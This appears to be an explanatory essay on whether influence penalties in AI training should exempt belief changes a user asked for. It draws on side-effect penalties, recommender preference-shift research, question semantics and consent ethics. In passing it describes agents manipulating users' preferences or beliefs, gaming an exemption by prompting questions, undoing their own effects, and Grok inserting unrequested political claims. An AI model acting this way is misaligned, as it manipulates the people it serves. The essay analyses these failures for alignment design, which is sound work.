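# Should AI influence penalties exempt belief changes the user asked for?

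## What is an influence penalty, and why would anyone exempt answers to questions?

An influence penalty is a term in an AI system's training objective that subtracts reward in proportion to how much the system changes what people believe or want. It is meant to prevent manipulation. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system (the "agent") acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. If the reward depends on what a person clicks, buys or approves of, the agent can increase it by changing what the person believes or wants. The penalty reduces the reward the agent gains by doing so.

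A plain answer to a question also changes a belief. Someone who asks whether a medicine interacts with alcohol wants to learn the answer, and a penalty on belief change punishes the agent for telling them. The proposed exemption for belief changes the user asked for is meant to avoid this.

A designer could avoid all this by penalizing manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false urgency, instead of belief change, but tactics seem to be a poor guide to influence. In the 1,035 human–AI conversations behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the presence of such tactics did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

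### Side effects and baselines

The idea comes from work on physical side effects. A robot that has to cross a room as fast as possible may break a vase on the way, because nobody put the vase into its objective, and nobody can list every object in the world that a robot should spare. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general remedy as a penalty on changing the environment at all. At each step the agent receives

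task reward − β × distance(actual state, baseline state)

where the baseline is the situation with which the designer compares the actual one, and β is a weight that sets how much a given distance costs. The weight also has to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. Walking round the vase costs the robot a second or two, so the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. An agent whose task is to make an omelette must break eggs, and there the task reward is large enough to cover the charge. No one has to tell the agent which breakages are intended.

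An influence penalty depends heavily on its baseline, the state that the penalty compares outcomes with. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is penalized for changes that other people cause. In a test environment from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent under this baseline takes the dish off the belt so that the customer cannot eat it. The usual alternative is the inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. To compute it, designers imagine the agent following a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always chooses to do nothing.

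That solves the sushi problem but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty while the vase is intact. Its best plan is to collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a stepwise version of the baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each step. The penalty then applies once to each action and never to inaction.

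Both failures are worse when the penalty applies to beliefs instead of vases. If the baseline is what the user believed at the start, the agent gains by keeping the user from learning anything from anyone. If the baseline is what the user would have believed had the agent stayed silent throughout, an agent that has already earned its reward for an answer keeps being penalized for as long as the user remembers it, so it gains by talking the user out of believing it. The stepwise baseline avoids this. But delayed effects are common in conversations, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that this baseline misses them unless the designer also compares how the two situations would unfold later.

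### A penalty on changing people's preferences

One such penalty has been implemented in code, for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over a long period can gain by shifting people's tastes towards ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a recommender that had not yet been deployed. They then compared the predicted preferences with the user's initial preferences and with those the user would develop if shown items at random. They call the shifts under random recommendations "natural" and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender.

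They measure distance by how much a user would have valued their chosen items under the baseline preferences. A recommender that has greatly changed someone's tastes scores badly, because the person would not have liked what they now watch before the change. The penalized training objective adds the two baseline values to ordinary engagement, with equal weight.

The tests used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. A "myopic" recommender looks only at the next choice, while a long-horizon one plans ahead.

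| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users toward similar tastes, and they chose items they would initially have found worthless. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to both baselines. Results were similar when the recommender trained against the learned model of users instead of the simulated users.

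These figures are weaker evidence than they might seem. The penalized systems were trained to raise the sum, so its rise mostly confirms that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous. Most relevant here, they concede that no list of safe shifts is complete, so the method "will conservatively penalize policies that might in reality be safe". A recommender that introduces a listener to chamber music they come to love moves them away from the baseline, as does one that steers them into conspiracy theories.

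In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) widened their focus from preferences to a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions. They defined influence as any difference from how that state would have evolved if the AI had done nothing. When they forbade all such influence, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They note that influence may be the main thing a tutor or therapy chatbot offers.

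They also tried a more permissive rule, which allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would rate the system at least as good as not having it. A true answer about a drug would plausibly pass. But in several of their examples the rule still allowed only inaction, because one possible version of the person who would rate the system worse is enough to rule it out, even if another would welcome it.

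### The medicine question

Suppose a user gives probability 0.3 to the true claim "this medicine interacts with alcohol". The user asks the agent whether it does. The agent answers truthfully and gives its evidence, and the user's probability rises to 0.95. The penalty's baseline is 0.3, because the user would have stayed there if the agent had done nothing.

To measure the distance, take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possibility, one multiplies its new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability over the old, and adds up the results. The total is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. Here there are two possibilities, that the medicine interacts with alcohol and that it does not:

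0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.3) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.7) ≈ 0.963 nats

(With the old belief first, the result would be about 1.50.) Suppose a helpful answer earns a task reward of 1 and the penalty weight is 2. The answer then scores 1 − 2 × 0.963, or about −0.93. Silence earns no reward and changes no belief, so it scores 0, and an agent that maximizes its score will stay silent.

The penalty is also largest where the answer helps most. Correcting a user who starts at 0.05, almost sure that the medicine is safe with wine, incurs a penalty of 2.65 nats. For a user who starts at 0.9, the penalty is about 0.02 nats. This pattern holds generally because the KL divergence from an old belief to a new one is a standard measure of how much a person has learned. A penalized agent may also become evasive, because a hedged reply that leaves the user at 0.6 incurs a penalty of only 0.19 nats.

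Lowering the weight, as with the omelette, would permit the honest answer once β fell below about 1.04, but it would also permit persuasion the user didn't ask for. Suppose the same agent can also earn a reward of 1 by persuading the user, unasked, that a certain brand of painkiller is the best one, and that its pitch raises the user's confidence in that claim from 0.5 to 0.8. That shift is only 0.19 nats, so blocking the pitch takes a weight above 5.2, and no single weight permits the answer while blocking the pitch. Lowering the weight worked for the omelette because its reward was large relative to the damage it did, whereas here the welcome change is five times the size of the unwelcome one and earns the same reward.

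Changing the baseline looks more promising. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical sketch without experiments, suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. Similarly, the baseline for the medicine question could be what the user would have believed after asking a pharmacist. A good pharmacist would also have moved the user to 0.95, so there would be no penalty. But the designer would need to know what a good human would have told this user on every subject, which is a large part of the original problem. The agent would also still be penalized for any belief change that comes from knowing more than the pharmacist.

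Kanwal and Tran cap how far a system may shift preferences, but for the factual beliefs that feed into those preferences, they require only that expected error not increase. The honest answer passes because it reduces the user's squared error from 0.49 to 0.0025. A false reassurance that moved the user from 0.3 to 0.05 would raise the error to about 0.90 and fail. Under the KL penalty, that lie is penalized by only 0.20 nats, about a fifth of the penalty for the honest answer, because the user was already leaning the wrong way.

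For questions of fact, this is probably the strongest alternative to an exemption. But someone has to supply the standard of evidence, and the rule as proposed covers only factual error, not moral disagreement. It also allows unsolicited persuasion that uses accurate, carefully chosen facts.

### Talking about the history of philosophy

People who propose influence penalties know about this problem. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that developers should give an AI one goal, corrigibility, which means roughly that the people it works for (its "principals") can always correct it. His tentative formula for how corrigible a policy is was

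empowerment × similarity

Empowerment measures how much more the principals' values shape events, through the principals' own actions, than they would under the do-nothing policy. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the principals' likely values under the AI's policy with their likely values under the do-nothing policy. Harms added similarity because empowerment alone gives an agent no reason to avoid brainwashing. He suggests, as one option, setting it to *e* to the power of minus the KL divergence, so a conversation that moved someone's values by 0.96 nats would multiply the score by about 0.38.

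Harms saw at once that this was too strict. It discourages the AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy. He knew of no better formalism. He also thought it might lead the AI to brainwash people into unlearning whatever it had taught them, just as an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back to cancel its effect. One reader objected that such an AI could not protect its principals from manipulation by others, even on request. Another suggested that an instruction might include its own budget of approved influence.

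Harms's case applies only partly to beliefs. The similarity term concerns values, so it would not penalize the answer about the medicine, which presumably leaves the user's values unchanged. Harms has also since marked the whole formalism as critically flawed, after finding that a subtracted term in his definition of power could reward an agent for making the universe as bad as possible by the standards of most values. That error is in the empowerment half of the formalism, so the retraction doesn't solve the philosophy problem, which comes from the similarity half.

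### The exemption, and two doubts about it

The proposed exemption keeps the penalty but applies little or none of it to belief change that comes from answering what the user asked. In the medicine case, the 0.963 nats are no longer penalized, so the answer scores 1 and silence still scores 0. The designer can then raise the weight to 6 without making silence the better response to the user's question. At that weight, the unsolicited pitch for the painkiller scores about −0.16, so the agent scores higher by staying silent.

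A request may not justify this treatment. Someone who asks a question does not know what the answer will be or which of their other beliefs it will change. A request also does not make the answer true. The false reassurance about alcohol and the honest warning answer the same question, so a rule based only on whether the user asked would exempt both.

The other doubt is whether an agent could exploit the exemption. If volunteered opinions are penalized and answers are not, an agent can raise its score by getting the user to ask. For example, it could remark that people are often surprised by which painkiller works best. If the user then asks which one, the pitch that scored −0.16 unprompted now scores 1.

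## What counts as a belief change the user asked for?

A rule that exempts belief changes the user asked for needs a way to tell which beliefs a question covers. Linguists and philosophers developed one while trying to explain what questions mean. Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, proposed that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. On his account, "Who walks?" stands for a set that contains "Mary walks", "John walks" and so on for everyone else.

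Those answers can overlap, since Mary and John may both walk. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, removed the overlap by making every answer complete. They treat a question as a partition of all the ways the world might be, a division into cells that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Two possibilities share a cell if the complete true answer is the same in both. "Does Mary walk?" has two cells. "Who walks?", asked about Mary and John, has four: neither, only Mary, only John, and both. A complete answer identifies the cell that contains the actual world.

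### The scope of a request

A medicine may or may not interact with alcohol, and the painkiller brand promoted in the unsolicited sales pitch may or may not be the best one, so there are four possibilities.

| Possibility | Medicine interacts with alcohol | Brand is the best painkiller | Cell for "Does it interact?" | Cell for "Does it interact, and is the brand the best?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
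| 1 | yes | yes | A | A1 |
| 2 | yes | no | A | A2 |
| 3 | no | yes | B | B1 |
| 4 | no | no | B | B2 |

Someone who asks only about the interaction wants to know whether the actual world is in cell A or cell B, not which row of that cell it is. So the scope of a request can be defined as the user's beliefs about which cell is actual. A reply stays within scope if it moves the user's confidence between cells without changing the relative likelihood of the rows inside each cell. "Yes, it interacts" stays within scope. "Yes, and this brand is the best painkiller" also moves confidence from row 2 to row 1, and a designer could penalize only that movement. Groenendijk and Stokhof similarly hold that when two replies settle a question, the one that says less is the better answer.

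This definition counts some side effects as requested. Suppose the user believes that their doctor would have mentioned any interaction. When they learn that there is one, they trust the doctor less. They didn't ask about the doctor, but the reply contained no information about the doctor either. The loss of trust follows from the user's earlier beliefs, and the proportions inside each cell have not changed. If the definition excluded such effects, hardly any answer would qualify, because people usually ask a question when the answer bears on something else.

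Requests differ in how finely they divide the possibilities. The coarsest question puts them all in a single cell. An example is whether the medicine either interacts or doesn't, which nobody needs to ask because the answer is always yes. The finest question, which Groenendijk and Stokhof phrase as "What is the world like?", gives each possibility its own cell. If a user asked that, every belief would be in scope and the exemption would cancel the whole penalty.

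Partitions fit some ordinary questions badly. If a user asks "If I take this tonight, can I drink tomorrow?", the reply "You won't be taking it tonight, because the pharmacy is shut" disposes of the question without resolving it in the way the user meant. A simple partition cannot mark that difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* points out. A later theory, inquisitive semantics, counts anything that resolves the issue as an answer. That suits linguists better, but it would make a poor exemption, because any stronger statement that includes a resolving answer also resolves the issue. "Yes, and this brand is the best painkiller" would therefore count as an answer too.

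### From factual questions to "change my mind"

The possible answers to a factual question are usually clear, and most of the doubt is about how detailed they should be. "Does this drug interact with alcohol?" has two possible answers, yes and no. Most people who ask it would also want to know whether "yes" means drowsiness or liver damage, but a strict reading leaves that out. It seems more sensible to read the question as "How does it interact, if at all?", but then somebody has to decide how far such readings may go.

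A request for advice, such as "Should I take this medicine or the other one?", has one cell for each option that might be best for the user. To settle it, the assistant must bring in facts about side effects or cost that the user did not mention. Those facts are in scope as far as they favour one option over the other. Exempting anything relevant to the question is risky because relevance is hard to define. Groenendijk and Stokhof tried to define replies that help indirectly, by linking the question to another one that may be easier to answer. They found that without a further condition, any new information would count as indirect help with any question. For instance, someone who learns that it is raining in Oslo could now settle the medicine question by finding out whether "if it is raining in Oslo, the medicine interacts" is true. Groenendijk and Stokhof excluded such cases by requiring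 that somebody might be able to answer the new question without knowing the answer to the old one. For an exemption, it is probably safer to require that the fact itself give the user some reason to prefer one cell to another.

Advice also depends on what the user cares about. If someone who would rather be in some pain than feel drowsy at work asks which medicine to take, they are asking which one suits that priority. Advice that works by changing the priority goes beyond the request, unless the user asked what they ought to care about.

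"Teach me philosophy" is a harder request because the learner cannot list the partition's cells. Someone who has never heard of compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if prior causes fix everything they do, is not wondering whether it is true. The request clearly covers changes to their beliefs about what philosophers have held and why. It less clearly covers changes to their own belief in free will. A course that could never change that belief would be a poor one, but a tutor who set out to persuade every student of one position would be doing more than the student asked. A reasonable rule would include whatever the learner concludes from a fair presentation and exclude conclusions the tutor produced by selecting arguments that favor them. The partition cannot make this distinction, which depends on how the tutor teaches rather than on which beliefs change.

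Suppose a user writes, "I think the city should ban cars from the centre. Change my mind." The subject is narrow, and there are only two positions. The user has said which one they favour and invited pressure towards the other, so they have asked for a one-sided case. They have not made clear what the assistant may do beyond arguing, or when the invitation expires. Many people who say this want to hear the strongest opposing case but would not want an assistant to wear them down over forty messages. The request also doesn't cover related beliefs, such as the user's opinion of the mayor who proposed the ban.

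A standing instruction such as "Tell me whenever I am wrong" names no subject, so the user supplies the subjects later by making claims. If they say that a medicine is safe with wine, they have in effect asked whether it is. Each new claim widens the request, bringing it closer to one as broad as "What is the world like?". The instruction plainly covers factual mistakes. It is doubtful whether it covers moral and political opinions, because there "wrong" may only mean that the assistant disagrees. It is also uncertain how long the instruction lasts, and whether it covers beliefs that the assistant inferred but the user never stated. The narrow reading seems better on each point, because people can hardly keep track of a permission they gave months ago for corrections they could not foresee.

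The hardest request to interpret is a bare "yes" to an assistant's offer. Suppose an assistant ends a reply with "Would you like to know why some doctors avoid this brand?" and the user types "yes". The request seems to cover the doctors' reasons, but the assistant chose that question and which possible answers it distinguishes. The offer had also already told the user that some doctors avoid the brand. Nobody had asked about that, and the later "yes" cannot make it a requested belief. It is uncertain how much the "yes" reveals about what the user wanted to learn, because an agent can easily obtain requests by making offers.

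### Content the question did not name

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, added political content that users hadn't asked for to many of its replies. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered twice since 2020, then added a paragraph about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). A baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got a similar addition.

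xAI's explanation, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the instructions the system receives along with each user's message. The change, made early on May 14, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Newsday (2025), the company attributed it to an employee and promised to publish Grok's prompts. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. Grok gave its own account when Nolan and Smith asked, saying that its creators had told it to accept the genocide claim as real. That is a chatbot's output, and it is weak evidence of what the prompt contained.

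Each possible answer to the HBO question is a number of name changes, and any view about South African farms is compatible with all of them. The added paragraph therefore falls outside the request. Its hedged tone makes no difference, because presenting an unfounded claim as an open question can also change a reader's beliefs. But the same reply also answered the user's question, so an exemption for whole replies would have covered the added paragraph too. The exemption therefore has to apply to particular beliefs.

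Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got back a reply about attacks on white farmers. She told Newsday that it hardly mattered what anyone said to Grok. Her remark suggests testing whether material would have appeared whatever the user asked. If so, it is not part of an answer. This test catches only crude cases. It would miss a sales pitch written to fit the HBO question, even though the user didn't ask for one.

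A user who asks for a fact has not asked for the assistant's opinions. If a user asks whether a medication interacts with alcohol and the assistant replies, "Yes, it interacts, and people who drink while on medication are irresponsible," it has answered the question and then tried to change a moral belief the user didn't ask about. If the user asks what the assistant thinks, its opinion is the answer. Even then, the user has asked only for the assistant's assessment, and it is up to the user to judge how far that should change their own view.

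Safety warnings are harder to classify. If a user asks whether the medicine interacts with alcohol, an assistant might reply "No, but don't drive after taking it." Most users would be glad to know this, but neither a yes nor a no to their question settles whether they can drive safely. It is better to treat the warning as unrequested and give serious warnings a separate permission, with its own standard of evidence. If a request covered everything the user would have wanted to be told, it would also cover a great deal of unsolicited persuasion, since an agent can usually argue that the user would want to hear what it has to say.

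Context is within scope when a true answer would mislead the user without it. Suppose the assistant replies "No interaction has been reported", which is true because nobody has tested the combination. A user who assumes that somebody has tested it will conclude that the medicine is safe with wine. Groenendijk and Stokhof make the general point that a true statement can lead someone to a false answer if they combine it with a false belief they already hold. The user asked which cell is actual and needs to know that the combination is untested to avoid ending up in the wrong one. That context is therefore within scope, even though it changes a belief about clinical testing that the question did not mention. This reasoning does not cover statements that the user could do without and still reach the right cell.

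That leaves questions that rest on a mistake, such as "Why did the regulator withdraw this medicine?" when no regulator did. Under the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the logicians Belnap and Steel, a question presupposes a statement if it can have a true answer only when that statement is true. Most theorists call "it was never withdrawn" a corrective answer and do not count it among the question's direct answers, so strictly the correction lies outside the partition. It should still be in scope, because the user wanted a true explanation, none exists, and the correction is the only honest reply that addresses their question.

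Penalizing corrections would also reinforce language models' existing tendency to leave false claims unchallenged. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. They turned each of about 13,000 claims into five increasingly insistent queries, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with sources supporting the claim. The models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims on average across the five queries, and between 37% and 70% in response to the most insistent one.

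Those models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, and a language model wrote most of the queries. The figures for the insistent level are also hard to interpret, because a person who demands an article defending a claim has asked for a piece of writing and may not want to learn whether the claim is true. But the milder queries resemble things people ask every day. An agent that already tends to go along with a mistaken user would have a further reason to do so if correcting the user reduced its reward. The reduction would be large, because users tend to be confident of what they presuppose.

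The definition covers only what must be true for the question to have an answer, so a user's mistake about when the medicine was withdrawn would not bring their views on drug regulation into scope. A correction that is in scope can still be wrong. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* reports in its subtitle that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general, so a designer who wants more corrections also needs a competent way to check them.

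The same 2026 paper also has its model check whether the question has a single clear answer. The partition account assumes that it does, and users often assume this wrongly. For example, "Is this medicine safe?" may have no answer until somebody specifies a dose and a patient. Telling the user this corrects an assumption in the question, as does pointing out that no regulator withdrew the medicine, and it is in scope for the same reason.

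### Asking, wanting the answer, and wanting to believe it

People can ask a question without wanting the answer. The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, which request information, from exam questions, which test what the other person knows. Golbeck's question about the dog-show photo was closer to an exam question, because she had heard that Grok was behaving oddly and wanted to see it for herself, not to learn about South Africa. People also want answers they never ask for, like a patient who is too embarrassed to mention a symptom. An assistant has only the user's words to go on, so under a rule based on requests, asking has to count as evidence of wanting to know, even though it will sometimes be misleading.

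People who ask a question normally want the true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by the logician Lennart Åqvist, in which asking a question means telling the hearer to make sure the speaker knows the answer, and nobody can know something false. Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish having an answer, having a true answer and knowing an answer. A user whom the assistant falsely reassures about alcohol has an answer, but a false one. A user who comes to believe in the interaction because the assistant invented a study has a true answer but does not know it.

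The false reassurance and the honest warning concern the same two cells, so scope alone can't distinguish them. But only the honest warning gives the user what they requested. An exemption limited to what the user requested would therefore have to require truth as well as scope, and the designer would need some way to check for truth.

Wanting an answer is also different from wanting to believe it. Someone who asks what an astrologer would predict for their week wants to know the prediction. If the reply leaves them expecting money on Thursday, it has changed a belief they did not ask to change. Other users want to hold a particular belief and have little interest in the answer. "A glass of wine is fine with this, isn't it?" may be a request for comfort. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models may treat agreement as what such a user wants. An exemption based on that desire would spare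 a false reassurance from the penalty but not an honest "no".

The exemption should depend on what the user asked, not on what they hope to believe. A patient who asks whether a biopsy found cancer wants to know the result, even if they dread having to believe it did, so bad news still answers their question.

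## Does the user's consent justify the exemption?

The scope of a question determines which belief changes the user asked for, but not why asking should excuse them from the penalty. The most familiar justification is consent. A surgeon who cuts someone open commits a serious assault unless the patient agreed to the operation, in which case the same cut wrongs nobody. Applied to beliefs, the argument runs:

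1. A change that would wrong a person if someone imposed it does not wrong them if they validly consented to it.
2. A user who asks a question validly consents to the belief changes within its scope.
3. The influence penalty exists to stop an agent from wronging people by changing their beliefs.

If all three hold, there is no reason to penalize requested belief change.

The first premise is widely accepted, but it covers only the person who consents. If a user asks an agent about a colleague and the agent responds with slander, the agent wrongs the colleague no matter what the user agreed to.

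The third premise is too simple. A stranger who shouts that your coat is on fire changes your beliefs without your consent but does you no wrong. The penalty falls on all belief change because designers can't reliably pick out the manipulative part. A request may therefore be evidence that a change is welcome, rather than permission for it. The difference matters when an agent manipulates someone who asked a question, because proof of the manipulation outweighs a request that is only evidence, while permission might still excuse what the agent did.

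Most of the doubt concerns the second premise.

### The conditions of valid consent

Medical and research ethics usually require consent to be informed, voluntary, competent and revocable. A typed question is normally voluntary. Someone holding a pill at midnight with no doctor to call has little choice but to ask a chatbot. However, need alone doesn't invalidate consent. If it did, no emergency patient could agree to surgery. It would be different if the agent had created the need.

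Competence is harder to judge because an assistant sees only text. Doctors judge whether a patient has the capacity to make a particular decision, and many require more capacity when the stakes are higher. A child can competently ask whether whales are fish. Someone in a manic episode who writes "convince me I don't need my lithium" probably can't competently consent to that. A reasonable rule would exempt ordinary factual questions without any check and withhold the exemption from one-sided persuasion about something as dangerous as stopping lithium.

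The ability to withdraw consent matters little for a one-line answer, because the user cannot unlearn what they have read. It matters much more for open-ended requests such as "Change my mind", where the exemption should end as soon as the user says "stop".

To give informed consent, the user would need to know who or what is answering, how reliable it is, whose interests it serves, and what it knows about them. Users often don't know these things, though an assistant could tell them. They would also need to know what they will come to believe, and nobody can tell them that without answering the question.

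### Agreeing to an answer before hearing it

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Someone deciding whether to let an answer change their beliefs has a similar problem, because they would need the answer to judge the change, and by then their beliefs would already have changed.

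In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper version of this problem. Some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what it is like, and the friends who recommend it are already vampires, with a vampire's preferences. Most answers from an AI assistant don't have this effect. A user who learns that a medicine interacts with alcohol still cares about the same things, though one who asks to be taught philosophy might not.

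The standard reply is that people often validly consent to processes with unknown results. Someone takes a genetic test for Huntington's disease because they don't know the result. Two companies that go to arbitration agree to a ruling that neither can predict. Their consent is valid because they understand what kind of process it is, how far they can trust it and what it might produce. Paul's own solution is similar. She thinks a person can rationally choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like, even if they can't predict whether they will enjoy it.

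This reply works well for closed questions. A user who asks whether a medicine interacts with alcohol can list both possible answers and has decided they want to know which is true. It works less well for the philosophy student, who can only agree to a method of teaching, so their consent depends almost entirely on whether the teaching is what they thought it was.

Consent to one process doesn't extend to another. A patient who agrees to a Huntington's test has not agreed to let the laboratory invent a result, even if the invented result is correct. Likewise, a user who consents to an honest answer has not consented to a false reassurance or an invented study. This makes consent to an honest answer a better basis for the exemption than the fact alone that the user asked.

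Even when a designer can check that an answer came from an honest process, consent matters because it separates people who want to know from people who don't. Consent may seem to add nothing in that case, since the penalty was never meant to stop honest information, but honest information can still be unwelcome. Many people at risk of Huntington's decline the test, and a relative who blurted out the result would wrong them, even though it was true.

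### Wanting to be changed

Asking a question is a rough sign that someone wants their mind changed. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose looking for that wish directly, in people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they liked it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would be pleased if a recommender changed their taste.

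Ashton and Franklin argue that analysing what caused a shift in preferences cannot show whether the shift was welcome. Their criticism covers the recommender penalty of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, which compared users with how they would have turned out under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin also note that researchers often use "preference" loosely enough to include beliefs, so the proposal extends naturally to answers.

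People also care about how their beliefs and preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such concerns "preference-change preferences" in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Someone might want to lose a prejudice and still object to losing it through subliminal messages. Likewise, a user who asks about a medicine would object to being persuaded by an invented study, even if the resulting belief were true.

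Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict an item's effect could ask the user's permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This works for tastes because a rating can mention violence without showing any, but a request to change a belief gives the answer away, as in "May I make you 95% confident that this medicine interacts with alcohol?" An assistant could still warn about side effects, for example that the answer might change how the user feels about their doctor.

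Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the system could get around the restriction by changing the user's meta-preferences first and then changing the preferences with the user's approval. They don't know how easy that would be. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a mild wish to like opera is not a request for six months of it. They add that people resolve conflicts among their preferences differently depending on their surroundings and on how the issue is presented. An agent that asks users what they wish to believe would therefore partly shape their answers.

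### Can someone consent to being manipulated?

Suppose a smoker writes, "Do whatever it takes to make me believe I can quit, and don't tell me how." The smoker wants the change and has accepted a method most people would reject.

Philosophers disagree about whether this would be manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation*, hold that manipulation has to be hidden from its target. On that view, a person who consents to a specific trick is unlikely to fall for it, because they know exactly what is coming. They can still consent in general terms, as people at a magic show agree to be fooled without knowing how. Ashton and Franklin side instead with Benn and Lazar, who think a method can manipulate people who see it and understand how it works. But Ashton and Franklin also describe manipulation as lacking the target's permission, which would make consent to it impossible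 by definition. These definitions don't settle whether an agent should do what the smoker asked.

Research ethics offers a partial precedent. The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exposed participants to potentially false claims from an AI. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information might be inaccurate, but they agreed without knowing which claims were false. Even with this consent, the researchers gave everyone assigned to hear arguments for a conspiracy a corrective debriefing before they left.

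The smoker's case also resembles self-binding, in which a person restricts their own later choices. In the usual example, which Jon Elster made famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begs for release. In a modern version from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. One could argue that the assistant should refuse because she foresaw this moment and planned for it, or that it should order the food because she is an adult who has changed her mind.

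But Ulysses is a poor model for the smoker. The ropes restrained his body, and once the ship had passed the island he could judge whether the plan had been wise. Psychiatric patients who leave instructions for their treatment during a future episode can usually do the same after they recover. Someone whom an agent has manipulated into a new belief may never again be able to judge it independently. The request seems most defensible if the user names the technique, sets an end date and reviews the result with someone other than the agent. Even then, handling such requests case by case is safer than exempting them automatically.

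### When the answer changes the judge

A later review is useful only if the reviewer's judgement is still sound. Carroll and colleagues built their model for cases where it may not be. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in their model the score depends on the person's current cognitive state, which the AI's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same action differently before and after such a change.

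In the paper's main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates exposure at −100 and would not want it even if he became a conspiracy theorist. But exposure turns him into one, and he then rates further exposure at +100 and would want it to continue even if he stopped believing. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his original state.

Suppose the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. The first exposure scores −100, the second brings the total to 0 and the third brings it to +100. With three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, and he approves of everything the AI does from the second step on.

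Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count. The table shows how each applies to Bob, starting from his original state.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, given three or more steps | Rewards changing the person who judges |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
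| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
| Bob at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Usually permits very little |
| Bob at the present step only | Leaves him alone | Can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
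| A version the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Leaves him alone | One dissenting version is enough to block an action |

Relying on consent given before the change is most like trusting Bob at the start. That looks right for Bob, but less so for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. An assistant that follows the original Derek's preferences makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he now rates every further step at −10. It is hard to believe that his earlier agreement should bind him indefinitely.

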